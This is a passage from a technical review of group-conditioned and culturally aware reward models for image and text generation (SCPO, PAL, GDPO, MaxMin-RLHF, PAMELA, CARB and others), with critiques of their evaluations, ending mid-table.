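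Rusnak anticipated two objections. The networks might be more familiar with beautiful images, but a statistical comparison found that the unattractive images more closely resembled ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs. The beautiful images might also cover fewer subjects, which would make agreement easier. To address this, he kept only one image per recognised subject in each group and added a dataset of mostly Asian art rated entirely by Chinese people, and the difference remained.

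These findings weaken the claim that learned aesthetics are purely Western, but they concern how networks organise images, not which images they score higher. Two networks could both place misty landscapes close together, yet reward models built on them could rank those landscapes in opposite orders. The Chinese and Western raters also judged different images, so the study can't show that they share a taste. US and Chinese raters did judge the same images in *Jury Duty*, and their evaluations showed no shared taste.

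Rusnak's argument is also compatible with disagreement about particular images. The earlier model splits a rater's preference into a component that everyone shares and one that differs between groups. If the shared component is large, a pooled model will work well for everyone on most pairs, such as a sharp photograph against a badly distorted one. It will still fail on pairs where the groups' differences outweigh what they share, which may include pairs containing a sharp wedding picture without a fire.

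## Reward models that represent groups separately

A group-conditioned reward model can give the same image a different score for each group. For the two wedding images compared earlier, it could learn a gap of +1.39 for viewers who don't know the ceremony and −1.39 for those who do, whereas the pooled model learned a single gap of 0.49. Designs differ mainly in how much of the model the groups share. If they share nothing, the model learns each group's scores only from that group's labels, and a small group has few. Sharing more of the model reduces the number of labels each group needs, but groups can then differ only in ways the design allows.

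### One model per group

The simplest design trains a separate network for each group *g*:

$$r_g(x,y) = r_{\theta_g}(x,y)$$

The parameters θ_g for group g depend only on that group's preference pairs, so every pair needs a group label and every group needs many pairs. A person from an unlisted group has no model, and a person who belongs to two groups has to pick one of those groups.

Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, make up for the small size of national datasets by starting from an existing general reward model, which they call the global model. Their method, SCPO, covers only text. They turned scores from PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, into preference pairs for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom because they took these countries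 to represent majority opinion.

SCPO first filters the pairs. It keeps a pair only if the global model gives the person's actual choice a probability below a threshold τ:

$$p_{\text{glo}}(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_l)\big) < \tau$$

With τ at 0.5, only choices that contradict the global model remain. SCPO then multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss for each remaining pair by a weight:

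$$W = \min\left(e^{\left(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_l)\right)/\beta},\; 1\right)$$

β controls how quickly the weight falls as the contradiction grows. Suppose a global model scored the wedding image without a fire 0.49 points higher, and an annotator chose the one with the fire. The model would give that choice a probability of 0.38, so the filter would keep it, and with β at 1 its weight would be 0.61. If the gap were 3 points, the weight would be 0.05.

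Oh and colleagues reason that a choice that strongly conflicts with the global model is more likely to be an error, while a mild disagreement may reflect a subtle cultural difference. Like Adaptive-DPO, their weighting cannot distinguish an error from informed disagreement.

The table shows average accuracy over the seven countries when the global model was a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The last column covers only test pairs where the person's choice contradicts the global model.

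| Training | All test pairs | Pairs that contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% by definition |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weight only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weight | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weight, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Oh and colleagues warn that a very high score in the last column may indicate a biased model. A model that reversed every judgement of the global model would score 100% there and about 41% overall, and the filter-only model's scores are close to these. With Tülu 3, a larger global model, filtering alone gave 39% overall, compared with about 37% for pure reversal. After filtering, every training pair contradicts the model that training starts from, so it can easily learn to reverse every judgement.

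SCPO's largest gain over ordinary training on a country's pairs was 6.7 points, in Mexico. The average gain was 1.3 points after tuning, and the tuned model still got about seven in ten of the contradicting pairs wrong. With Tülu 3, training on all of a country's pairs raised average accuracy only from 62.6% to 62.9%, and weighting raised it to 63.0%. The national figures are also uncertain because some test groups were very small. Oh and colleagues held out about 15% of users for testing and included countries with as few as 21 respondents, which leaves three or four test users in the smallest countries.

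They also compared the models' scores with national survey answers in GlobalOpinionQA. Average similarity rose from 83.0% to 89.7%, but the average covers only four countries, chosen because SCPO had done best there on PRISM. Similarity fell slightly in one of the four, Australia.

### A shared model plus a correction

A second design gives all groups the same description of an output but lets them weight its features differently:

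$$r_g(x,y) = (G + b_g)^\top s(x,y)$$

The vector *s* scores the output on several dimensions, *G* holds the weights everyone shares, and *b_g* is the group's correction to those weights. Suppose *s* has two dimensions, ritual detail and sharpness, and the image with the fire scores one point higher than the other image on ritual detail and one point lower on sharpness. With *G* at (0.2, 0.7), the shared model scores the image with the fire 0.5 below the other image. For a group with a correction of (1, 0), the model scores it 0.5 above.

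*Personalize at Test Time* uses this formula for individuals. Its developers had a vision-language model label 50,000 images for about 512 visual attributes, such as art style and mood. They compressed these into 50 dimensions and trained a network to score new images on them. They then fitted the weights to each person's choices with a penalty on large corrections:

$$\max_{G,\{b_u\}} \sum_u \sum_i \log \sigma\big((G+b_u)^\top \Delta s_{u,i}\big) - \gamma_b \sum_u \|b_u\|^2$$

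where *u* is a person and Δ*s* is the difference between the chosen and rejected images on the 50 dimensions. The penalty keeps a person with few recorded choices close to *G*. Someone with no recorded choices gets a correction of zero, and so does someone who fits no group in a version built for groups. They receive the population's average taste, much as they would from a pooled model.

The design can also include one correction for the country and another for the person. That would match the earlier model of disagreement, which splits a preference into shared, group and individual parts. It would need data from several people per group, each making several choices.

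### A mixture of prototypes

Nobody has to name the groups in Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*. They build on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Coombs proposed. It assumes that each person has an ideal point in a space of possible outputs and prefers whichever output lies closer to it. In PAL, each person's ideal point is a blend of *K* prototypes that everyone shares:

$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k w_{ik} = 1$$

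$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = h\big(\|f(y_2;x) - f(a_i)\|^2 - \|f(y_1;x) - f(a_i)\|^2\big)$$

The model learns the prototypes *p_k*, the mapping *f* and each person's weights *w_ik*, while *h* is an increasing function such as the logistic. Suppose the only dimension is ceremonial detail, with prototypes at 0.2 and 0.9. A person with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 has an ideal point of 0.725 and so prefers an image at 0.8 to one at 0.3.

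In a second version, the prototypes depend on the prompt, and an output's score is its inner product with the person's blend of prototypes. This suits images better, because knowing a person's ideal wedding picture is little help in predicting their ideal landscape.

PAL needs several choices per person and a way to link them, such as a user number, but no group labels. To place a new person, it keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only that person's weights. It represents someone between groups as a blend of prototypes, and uses the nearest blend for anyone whose taste lies outside them all. In the example above, it would treat someone who wants a detail level of 1.0 as wanting 0.9. PAL may therefore serve a small minority poorly if no prototype is close to its tastes.

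Chen and colleagues first tested PAL on data with two known groups, which they created by adding colour filters to *Pick-a-Pic* images so that each group had different colour preferences. In one mix of filtered and original pairs, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, against 75.4% for a model with a single set of preferences. Separate simulations showed that using several prototypes can lower accuracy when each person supplies too few choices.

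Using a two-layer network on top of frozen CLIP features, PAL reached 71.1% accuracy on the original *Pick-a-Pic* data, close to PickScore's 71.9%. On part of a later version that did not overlap with PickScore's training data, PAL reached 70.0% and PickScore 68.0%. These results show that a small network can be enough. They do not show that people differ, because Chen and colleagues report that even one prototype beat earlier models. On a dataset of text summaries, PAL's accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype and 59.7% with five.

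They blame the data. Only 701 of the 12,487 *Pick-a-Pic* training pairs labelled by different users produced a disagreement, and they attribute this low number partly to strict instructions. This agreement rate of about 94% is hard to reconcile with Kirstain and colleagues' finding that human experts predicted users' choices with 68% accuracy, so the pairs that several people labelled may be unusually easy.

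### A latent variable inferred from choices

In variational preference learning, all users share one reward model, which takes an extra input *z* that summarises a person's preferences. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, call this a latent variable because nobody observes it directly. An encoder network reads a few of the person's choices, *D_u*, and estimates a probability distribution for *z*. The standard training objective for a model of this kind is

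$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\Big[\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i},z) - r(x_i,y_{l,i},z)\big)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards values of *z* that predict the person's choices. The second keeps the encoder's estimate *q* close to a starting distribution *p*, so that a few choices do not produce an extreme profile.

The earlier wedding example shows how to infer a person's group from her choices. Suppose 30% of people know the ceremony and choose the fire 80% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 20% of the time. If a stranger chooses the fire once, the chance that she knows the ceremony rises from 30% to 63%. A second such choice, on a different pair, raises it to 87%.

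The method needs several choices per person but no group labels. Because *z* can vary continuously, a person doesn't have to belong to any group. Someone with no recorded choices gets the starting distribution, and the spread of the estimate measures the model's uncertainty about them. Poddar and colleagues reduce the number of choices needed from a new person by using active learning, which selects informative questions. In the wedding example, a pair that differs only in the fire would be more informative than one that differs in ten ways.

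They also note that the size of score differences can vary widely between people, which is a problem when personal rewards are used for tuning. Someone who prefers a type of image 95% of the time gets a score gap of 2.94, while someone who prefers it 60% of the time gets 0.41. A generator tuned on both rewards would gain about seven times as much from pleasing the first person. Poddar and colleagues bound the rewards with a pairwise classification scheme. They tested the method in three simulated robotics environments and on two language tasks, but not on cultural preferences in images.

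### Combining group scores into one objective

A developer can keep the groups' rewards separate and give each user a different result. If everyone must share one generator, the developer has to combine them. The most obvious rule is a weighted average:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(x,y) = \sum_g w_g\, r_g(x,y)$$

where the weights *w_g* might be population shares. The max-min rule instead maximises the reward of the worst-served group:

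$$\max_\pi \min_g\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) supports this approach with the impossibility result that tuning a language model on a single reward cannot align it with diverse preferences. In the wedding example, the two groups choose the image without a fire with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so any single prediction must be off by at least 0.3 for at least one group.

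Chakraborty and colleagues also describe a setting in which single-reward training follows the majority and ignores the minority completely. This does not always happen, because an option other than the majority's choice can have the highest Borda count.

The average and max-min rules can choose different images. Suppose the prompt is just "a wedding", and the generator can show a church ceremony, a couple dancing at a reception or a Hindu ceremony. Group G makes up 70% of users and group H 30%, with these invented scores:

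| Image | Group G | Group H | Weighted average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church ceremony | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.69** | 0.2 |
| Reception | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.6** |
| Hindu ceremony | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.2 |

Averaging selects the church and max-min selects the reception. Averaging would also select the reception if group G's share fell below about 57%, so its result depends on group size. Max-min protects a group of 3% as much as one of 30%, but it also lets a very small group with unusual demands determine the result for everyone.

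Max-min is also sensitive to the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores. Adding 0.5 to all of group H's scores would not change how well they fit its choices. The weighted averages would all rise by 0.15, so the church would still rank first. But each image's lower score would become 0.7 for the church, 0.6 for the reception and 0.2 for the Hindu ceremony, so max-min would now choose the church too, even though neither group's choices have changed. Before applying max-min, a developer has to put the groups on a common scale, for example by measuring how often each group prefers an image to the same set of reference images.

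### Matching the distribution of opinions

A generator can also vary its outputs in proportion to how many people prefer each one. If everyone in groups G and H prefers their own group's favourite, it would show the church 70% of the time, the Hindu ceremony 30% of the time, and never the reception, which was the max-min choice.

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, apply this idea to disagreement within a group. Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), tunes a text generator directly, without a reward model. The generator first selects a belief *b*, such as "somewhat good job" in answer to a survey question, and then writes a response *y* that expresses it:

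$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_b p_\theta(y \mid b,x)\, p_\theta(b \mid x)$$

The loss has one part for each step:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(b \mid x),\, p^*(b \mid x)\big) - \log p_\theta(b \mid x) + L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l \mid x, b)$$

The first two terms train the choice of belief, and the target *p\** is the share of the group that holds each belief. The last term is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt. Two responses that express opposite views no longer compete directly, because each is preferred under a different belief.

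Yao and colleagues used national answer shares from GlobalOpinionQA and had GPT-3.5 write dialogues expressing the answers. For Pythia-2.8B, the larger of the two models they trained, the table shows the distance between the generator's beliefs and the national distribution, where zero is a perfect match.

| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
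| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

Ordinary DPO made the match much worse than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the example responses. During training, the DPO model increasingly favoured responses that expressed majority beliefs, while its margins for minority beliefs were negative and kept falling. GDPO improved the match, as expected, since its loss directly penalises the distance. Because GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, the experiment shows that the method can reproduce survey percentages, but it doesn't show that people in these countries would like the results.

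GDPO needs a list of beliefs and the share of people who hold each one. It also needs a separate model for each group. For images, a belief might be the type of ceremony to draw, though Yao and colleagues did not test this. A person with a minority opinion will find it represented across many outputs, but any single output may still express another view.

### Reward models for individual taste in images

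Since SCPO and GDPO cover only text, the best evidence that conditioning works for images comes from models of individuals. In *Personalize at Test Time*, one set of weights shared by all 631 *Pick-a-Pic* users predicted 69.5% of their held-out choices, while personal weights predicted 77.1%. Personal weights did better even for people with only 11 to 20 training pairs. However, if a person's training and test pairs share prompts, the result may overstate how well the weights capture lasting taste.

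*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) uses written reasoning instead of numerical weights. Its model, PIGReward, takes a few of a user's past choices and writes an explanation for each. It then generates criteria suited to that user, scores two new images on them and predicts which one the user will prefer. It requires no further training for new users.

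Lee and colleagues tested PIGReward on PIGBench, a benchmark they built by having people rank sets of four images made from simple prompts. PIGReward predicted 84.9% of preferences. The best model that didn't use a person's past choices reached 67.9%, and GPT-4o, which was given them, reached 64.2%. On *Pick-a-Pic*, PIGReward's accuracy was only 63.8%, against 59.9% for the best model without past choices. PIGBench has records from just 75 people. Lee and colleagues also removed image sets that seemed unlikely to divide opinion, so the large gain applies to pictures selected to bring out personal taste.

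*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe et al., 2026) presents about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 recent AI-generated images, with about 15 people rating each image. Its reward model, PAMELA, combines the image and prompt with a demographic profile and a learned vector for each user. For a new person, PAMELA uses 15 images they have rated to find the five training users with the most similar taste, then blends those users' vectors.

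PAMELA correctly ordered 66.3% of image pairs for new users, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which gives each image the same score for every user. Many pairs involve little disagreement, so Maerten and colleagues also tested pairs on which users had opposite preferences. A single score for each image would get half of these choices right. PAMELA got 61.4% right for users it had seen in training, but only 55.2% for new users.

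They also used PAMELA to revise prompts for six people, who then compared the resulting images without knowing how each was made. Images optimised for the viewer had an Elo score of 1065, compared with 1038 for images optimised for somebody else and 1016 for unoptimised images. The 27-point difference between the first two means that people would choose an image optimised for them over one optimised for somebody else about 54% of the time. Personal taste had an effect, but much of the improvement came from qualities that the other participants liked too.

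### Country labels and individual choices

If a model already knows some of a person's choices, a country label may add little. Maerten and colleagues tested PAMELA without demographic profiles, which include age, gender and nationality. Averaged over their own data and two older datasets, accuracy without the profiles fell from 70.6% to 70.3% for new users and rose from 73.1% to 73.8% for users seen in training.

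However, removing the personal vector raised accuracy for new users to 71.9%. Maerten and colleagues suggest that the model then relied more on demographics. The vector, blended from five other people, may also have been a poor guess at a new user's preferences. The researchers did not test nationality separately, so neither this result nor the earlier one measures the value of a country label. The images covered subjects such as art, fashion, food and architecture, and were not chosen to test knowledge of cultural practices.

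Knowing a person's country probably helps most in predicting their choices when their past choices don't cover the subject of the prompt. A person may have compared hundreds of landscapes without revealing whether she expects a fire at a Hindu wedding. Her country is some guide to that, though her religion or her answer to a single question about the ceremony would be a better one. To test this directly, researchers could predict people's choices for culturally specific prompts from their past choices alone, then add their country and measure the change in accuracy. None of the three studies of individual image preferences does this.

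Country labels are also useful for evaluation. Oh and colleagues point out that a personalised model can have good average accuracy across users without working equally well for each population. A developer could leave country out of the model's input but still use it to check whether, for example, predictions are worse for Nigerian users than for Canadian ones.

### The stereotyping objection

A reward model conditioned on group labels can apply a group's average preference to every member. If 80% of a group prefer the wedding image with the fire, the model will score that image higher for everyone in the group, including the 20% who prefer the other one. Any national average would also conflict with the preferences of some of the Pakistani workshop participants who disagreed about images of traditional dress.

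Oh and colleagues acknowledge that national averages can hide minorities within a country and encourage the idea that each culture has a fixed essence. They present SCPO's weighting as a safeguard against extreme preferences in a country's data. But the weighting pulls the country's model towards the global model, so it does little to help a person whose preferences differ from both.

One reply is that a pooled model also imposes an average, often a less suitable one. In the wedding example, the pooled model scores the image without a fire higher, which suits only 20% of this group, while the group-conditioned model suits 80%. This is a good argument when the label is the only information available, but it doesn't justify relying on the label after a person's choices contradict it.

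A stronger reply is to treat the label as a first guess. In the earlier example with two types of person, suppose that, based on her country, a viewer has only a 10% chance of knowing the Hindu ceremony. If she chooses the image with the fire in three different pairs, the estimate rises to 88%. A shared model with separate corrections for country and person could work similarly. The label would matter most for new users, who would need a way to change or remove it.

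PAL and variational preference learning avoid assigned labels, but they need a record of each person's choices, which can mean collecting more personal data than a crude label would require. *Personalize at Test Time* warns that such histories, and the preference weights inferred from them, may reveal sensitive information.

GDPO represents disagreement within a country. A generator that matches the distribution of opinions there will sometimes show the less common view, so it is less likely to present one national taste as universal. But it also reproduces whatever opinions the target distribution contains, including any stereotypes that people in the country hold about their own minorities.

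A developer can also use the group label for the culture in the picture instead of the viewer's. For a prompt about a Hindu wedding, the model would use judgements from people who know the ceremony. This avoids guessing a viewer's taste from her nationality, and it works better for judging accuracy than beauty. It doesn't help when people from the depicted culture disagree with each other.

### Tests on images and cultural groups

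In the studies covered here, methods tested on separate national groups used text, while methods tested on image preferences modelled individuals or artificial groups.

| Method | Tested on image preferences | Tested on cultural groups |
|---|---|---|
| SCPO | No, text only | Yes, seven countries |
| PAL | Yes, *Pick-a-Pic* | No, individuals and artificial groups |
| Variational preference learning | No, simulated robotics and language tasks | No, users with conflicting preferences |
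| MaxMin-RLHF | No, language models | No, majority and minority user groups |
| GDPO | No, text only | Yes, survey data from three countries |
| *Personalize at Test Time* | Yes, 631 *Pick-a-Pic* users | No, individuals |
| PIGReward | Yes, including 75 records in PIGBench | No, individuals |
| PAMELA | Yes, about 70,000 ratings | No, nationality is only one part of a user's profile |

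## Training a reward model to notice cultural detail

Giving each group its own reward model does not help if the model fails to detect the details that the group's members noticed. A Brazilian rater for *CulturalFrames* rejected an image of friends eating feijoada, a stew traditionally made with black beans, partly because it showed a brownish liquid with what looked like green peas. Even if every Brazilian agreed, the label would record only which image won. The two images probably also differ in lighting, faces and furniture, and the model could learn to reward any of these differences instead.

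The model can fail in two ways. Its later layers may compress the picture and drop the peas before the model computes a score, or the model may represent the peas without having learned that they matter. More labels from Brazilians would gradually help with the second problem but do little about the first.

### The Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Model

Chang and Chen use the Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Model to address both problems. They built it on Phi-3.5-vision, an open vision-language model with about four billion parameters. The reward model takes a prompt, an image and a fixed instruction, and returns one score.

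The instruction, which Chang and Chen call a cultural probe, directs the model towards the five areas that the *CulturalFrames* prompts cover: family, greetings, etiquette, religion and dates of significance. Because the instruction is the same for every prompt, it can't specify what belongs in feijoada or at a Hindu wedding. That knowledge has to come from Phi-3.5-vision itself or from the training pairs.

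The image encoder produces *n* vectors, called visual tokens, and a small network called the projector converts them into a form the language model can read. An ordinary scalar head would compute the score only from the language model's final state for the last token. Chang and Chen argue that information about small objects and gestures may have weakened by that stage.

Their head, called SkipCA (skip-connection cross-attention), lets the last token look back at the visual tokens as they were before the language model processed them. Let *e_h* be the final state of the last token and *e_v* the visual tokens:

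$$Q = e_h W_Q, \qquad K = e_v W_K, \qquad V = e_v W_V$$

$$f(e_h, e_v) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V, \qquad r(t,i) = l\big(f(e_h,e_v)\big)$$

The matrices *W* are learned, *d_k* is the length of the query and key vectors, and *l* is a linear layer that outputs the score for image *i* and prompt *t*. The query *Q* is computed from the last token, and each key in *K* is computed from a visual token. The softmax turns the match values between the query and the keys into weights that sum to one. If three tokens covering the stew, the faces and the wall had match values of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the result would depend mostly on the stew.

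Because *l* is linear, the score in these equations is a weighted average of one value per visual token, plus a constant. The prompt affects only the weights. This works well for a visible mistake, such as peas in the stew, because the model can give that region a low value and a high weight. A missing sacred fire is harder to penalise because no region shows it. The model's final state has to encode the absence and shift weight towards other tokens with low values.

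Chang and Chen freeze the image encoder and the original language model. They train the projector, the new head and low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add the product of two narrow matrices to each large weight matrix. At their rank of 128, adapting a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix means training 768,000 numbers instead of nine million. In total, they train about 308 million parameters, or 7% of the network. They use the Bradley-Terry loss given earlier.

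*Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented most of this design a year earlier. Its model, LLaVA-Reward, also combines Phi-3.5-vision, a head called SkipCA, LoRA and a Bradley-Terry loss. Chang and Chen do not cite the paper. Their own contributions are the cultural instruction and the training on cultural pairs.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the SkipCA head with a plain one on MJ-Bench, a benchmark of image pairs. With SkipCA, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 55.2% on safety and from 87.3% to 91.1% on visual flaws, but fell from 68.2% to 66.1% on matching the image to the prompt. A missing fire is a mismatch between the picture and what the prompt implies, so it is closest to the prompt-matching test, where the head did not help.

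### Margin filtering

Chang and Chen converted the single-image ratings in *CulturalFrames* into pairs and removed those with a small margin, meaning a small difference between the two images' human scores. With *s̄* as an image's average score and *m* as the threshold, such a filter keeps a pair only if

$$|\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_2| \ge m$$

The filter removed about 9% of the pairs and left 3,323. Chang and Chen used 70% for training, 15% for choosing between versions of the model and 15% for the final test.

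Filtering out near-ties makes sense because their labels are often wrong, and a model trained on many of them partly fits noise.

But a small margin between average scores doesn't show whether raters disagreed. Suppose one image gets scores of 5, 5 and 1, and the other gets 4, 4 and 3. Both average 3.67, so the filter removes the pair, even though raters disagreed sharply about the first image. If the second image had scored 2, 2 and 2, the filter would keep the pair, but its label would not reflect that disagreement. A filter that also used the spread of individual scores could separate near-ties where raters agreed from those where they didn't.

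Chang and Chen filtered the pairs before splitting them, which makes the test easier as well. Their model was 83.49% accurate on the test. If it could only guess on the removed pairs, its accuracy over all pairs would be about 80%. The same correction would lower rival models' accuracy too, so filtering inflates the absolute figures more than the gaps between models.

### Accuracy and ablations

The table compares the model with four general scorers. CLIPScore measures the similarity between CLIP's representations of the prompt and the image. VQAScore is the probability a vision-language model assigns to the answer "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

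| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Trained on *CulturalFrames* pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and Chen's model | 83.49% | Yes |
| VQAScore | 76.83% | No |
| GPT-4o | 72.54% | No |
| PickScore | 67.96% | No |
| CLIPScore | 52.60% | No |

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Without SkipCA, accuracy fell from 83.49% to 81.10%. Removing the instruction lowered accuracy more, and the two weakest of the four versions scored 77.43% and 74.68%.

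These four percentages all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 545 pairs, so SkipCA's gain is 13 pairs. That gain is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the versions with and without SkipCA gave different answers on fewer than about 44 pairs. Even this threshold is too lenient, because the calculation treats pairs as independent, and pairs from the same prompt share images.

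The instruction's effect is larger but harder to interpret. Chang and Chen trained the model with the instruction and removed it only at test time, so some of the lost accuracy could come from giving the model a kind of input it had never seen in training. A fairer test would train a second model without the instruction.

Another result also gives reason to doubt that the instruction itself has such a large effect. Nayak and colleagues gave GPT-4o, acting as a judge, the detailed guidelines they had written for human raters, which explain explicit and implicit expectations. Its rank correlation with human ratings of fit to the prompt rose only from 0.30 to 0.32. The improvement was statistically significant but small, even though the guidelines are much more specific than the names of five areas of life.

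### Doubts about the comparison

The 6.7-point lead over VQAScore comes from comparing a model trained on *CulturalFrames* with models that were not. This training teaches a model about culture, but also how these raters use their scale and what usually distinguishes these images. A useful comparison would be PickScore or the plain Phi-3.5-vision model with a linear head, trained on the same pairs without the instruction.

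A reward model trained this way could learn to judge images by their generator's style rather than by cultural details such as garments or utensils. The same four generators made the training and test images, and raters gave GPT-Image the highest overall scores and Stable Diffusion the lowest, so recognising the generator could be enough to order many pairs correctly. Testing a rule that always prefers the image from the generator with the higher average score would show how many pairs can be ordered this way.

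Many of the pairs probably don't depend on implicit expectations either. The margin filter selects pairs only by their scores, although Chang and Chen describe the pairs as emphasising such cases. Explicit complaints outnumber implicit ones in *CulturalFrames*, and VQAScore, which measures only whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, gets more than three quarters of the pairs right. In one of Chang and Chen's examples, the prompt describes a priest blessing herbs in a German country church, and the rater complained that one image showed no church. The model correctly scored that image lower, at 0.05 against 0.54 for the preferred image, but the missing church was an explicit part of the prompt. Accuracy on pairs where raters' only complaints were implicit would be more informative, and *CulturalFrames* has the labels needed to calculate it.

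Chang and Chen do not state whether pairs from one prompt can appear in both training and test data. This matters because the labels come from average scores, so the pairs from one prompt always form a consistent order. A model that learned in training that image A beats B and B beats C could predict that A beats C without understanding anything about the culture. If each prompt had three pairs and the researchers assigned pairs at random, about 91% of test pairs would share a prompt with at least one training pair. There is a hint that the researchers split the data by prompt instead. Exactly 15% of the pairs would be 498, not 545, and splitting by prompt tends to produce such uneven numbers, though other procedures could too.

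An earlier version of the paper reported 80.54% for the model and the same four baseline accuracies as the current version. None of those four is a possible score on 545 pairs, even if ties count as half a point. The most likely explanation is that Chang and Chen tested the baselines on a different set of pairs, which would make the size of the model's lead uncertain. The model's accuracy also changed by about three points between versions, more than SkipCA's gain.

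GPT-4o does not represent automated judges in general well, because it dates from 2024 and newer general models do much better on other image benchmarks. Chang and Chen also count a pair as correct only if the preferred image gets a strictly higher score, so every tie counts as an error. Scalar models almost never produce ties, but judges that pick from a short scale often do. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a safety judge called ImageGuard tied on every pair and scored 0%.

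The reward's effect on a generator is also unknown. Chang and Chen propose it as a signal for tuning generators but acknowledge that they did not tune any. Zhou and colleagues used LLaVA-Reward to steer the image generator SDXL by keeping the more promising of several partly finished images, which raised SDXL's GenEval score from 0.56 to 0.65. This shows that a reward model of this design can guide generation. However, GenEval does not test culture, and steering towards a cultural score might simply add whatever props the model associates with a country.

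The model also has no information about who is judging. Like any pooled model, it doesn't need this information on *CulturalFrames*, but if Indian and German viewers disagreed about the same pair, it would produce the same score gap for both groups.

### CARB and surface features in text

Another way to direct a model towards cultural detail is to have it write down what matters before it judges. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) develops such a method for chatbot answers, using only text in its experiments.

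They first built CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 questions covering ten cultures and four domains: everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language, including idioms. The cultures are in effect language groups. For example, Saudi, Iraqi and Jordanian culture all count as Arabic, and Spain is grouped with Mexico. For each question, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

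CARB's labels come from how each answer was generated, not from people's choices. Zhang and colleagues had strong language models write the good answers using a reference text about the right culture, and had a wider range of models write the bad ones using deliberately mismatched references. Three annotators then checked 200 questions per culture, with agreement above 80%. CARB therefore tests whether a model recognises which answer fits a source about the culture, but it cannot show whether people there would reject the source or disagree about it.

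General text-only judges that write out a verdict, such as Qwen3-235B, led the ranking with up to 76.5%. The best scalar reward model, a version of Skywork-Reward, reached 73.0%. Models did best on safety and worst on values. Performance on CARB also predicted how useful a reward model was for training. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the same chatbot with each of 17 reward models, CARB accuracy explained more than 60% of the variation in the resulting chatbots' scores on cultural tasks. M-RewardBench, a translated version of a general benchmark, explained less than 10%.

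Zhang and colleagues tested what the models respond to by editing answers to 300 questions about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. One edit changed the central cultural fact but kept the name of the culture. The other three removed the culture's name, changed the answer's language or rephrased the answer. A good model should react strongly to the first edit and weakly to the rest. Three of the ten models did so, and all three were among the highest-ranked. The other seven reacted more to the surface changes than to the change of fact.

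So reliance on surface features is common but not universal. An equivalent test for images would remove only the fire from a wedding picture, separately change only the original picture's lighting or style, and compare how much each edit changes the score. This would measure attention to cultural detail more directly than accuracy on pairs that differ in many ways at once.

### Think-as-Locals

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a language model to write explicit criteria for a culturally appropriate answer and then say which of two answers is better. The reward for training has two parts. The first is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The second measures how much the written criteria *z* help the model reach the correct verdict *j* for question *q* and answers *y₁* and *y₂*:

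$$R_{\text{appr}} = \frac{1}{|j|}\sum_{t}\Big[\log p(j_t \mid q,y_1,y_2,z) - \log p(j_t \mid q,y_1,y_2)\Big]$$

The sum runs over the |*j*| tokens of the correct verdict. If the model gives a one-token verdict a probability of 0.5 without criteria and 0.8 with them, this part of the reward is 0.47. If misleading criteria lower the probability to 0.3, it is −0.51.

Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes several sets of criteria and verdicts, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average:

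$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \eta}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely, while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. If three of four attempts are correct and only correctness counts, *A* is 0.58 for each correct attempt and −1.73 for the wrong one. If all four are correct, correctness alone gives every attempt an *A* of zero, so the model learns nothing from it, but the second part of the reward can still favour the criteria that helped most.

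Zhang and colleagues evaluated the method on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. RM-R1, in the table below, is another reward model that generates written reasoning before its final judgment.

| Model | M-RewardBench | CARB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 77.1% | 62.6% |
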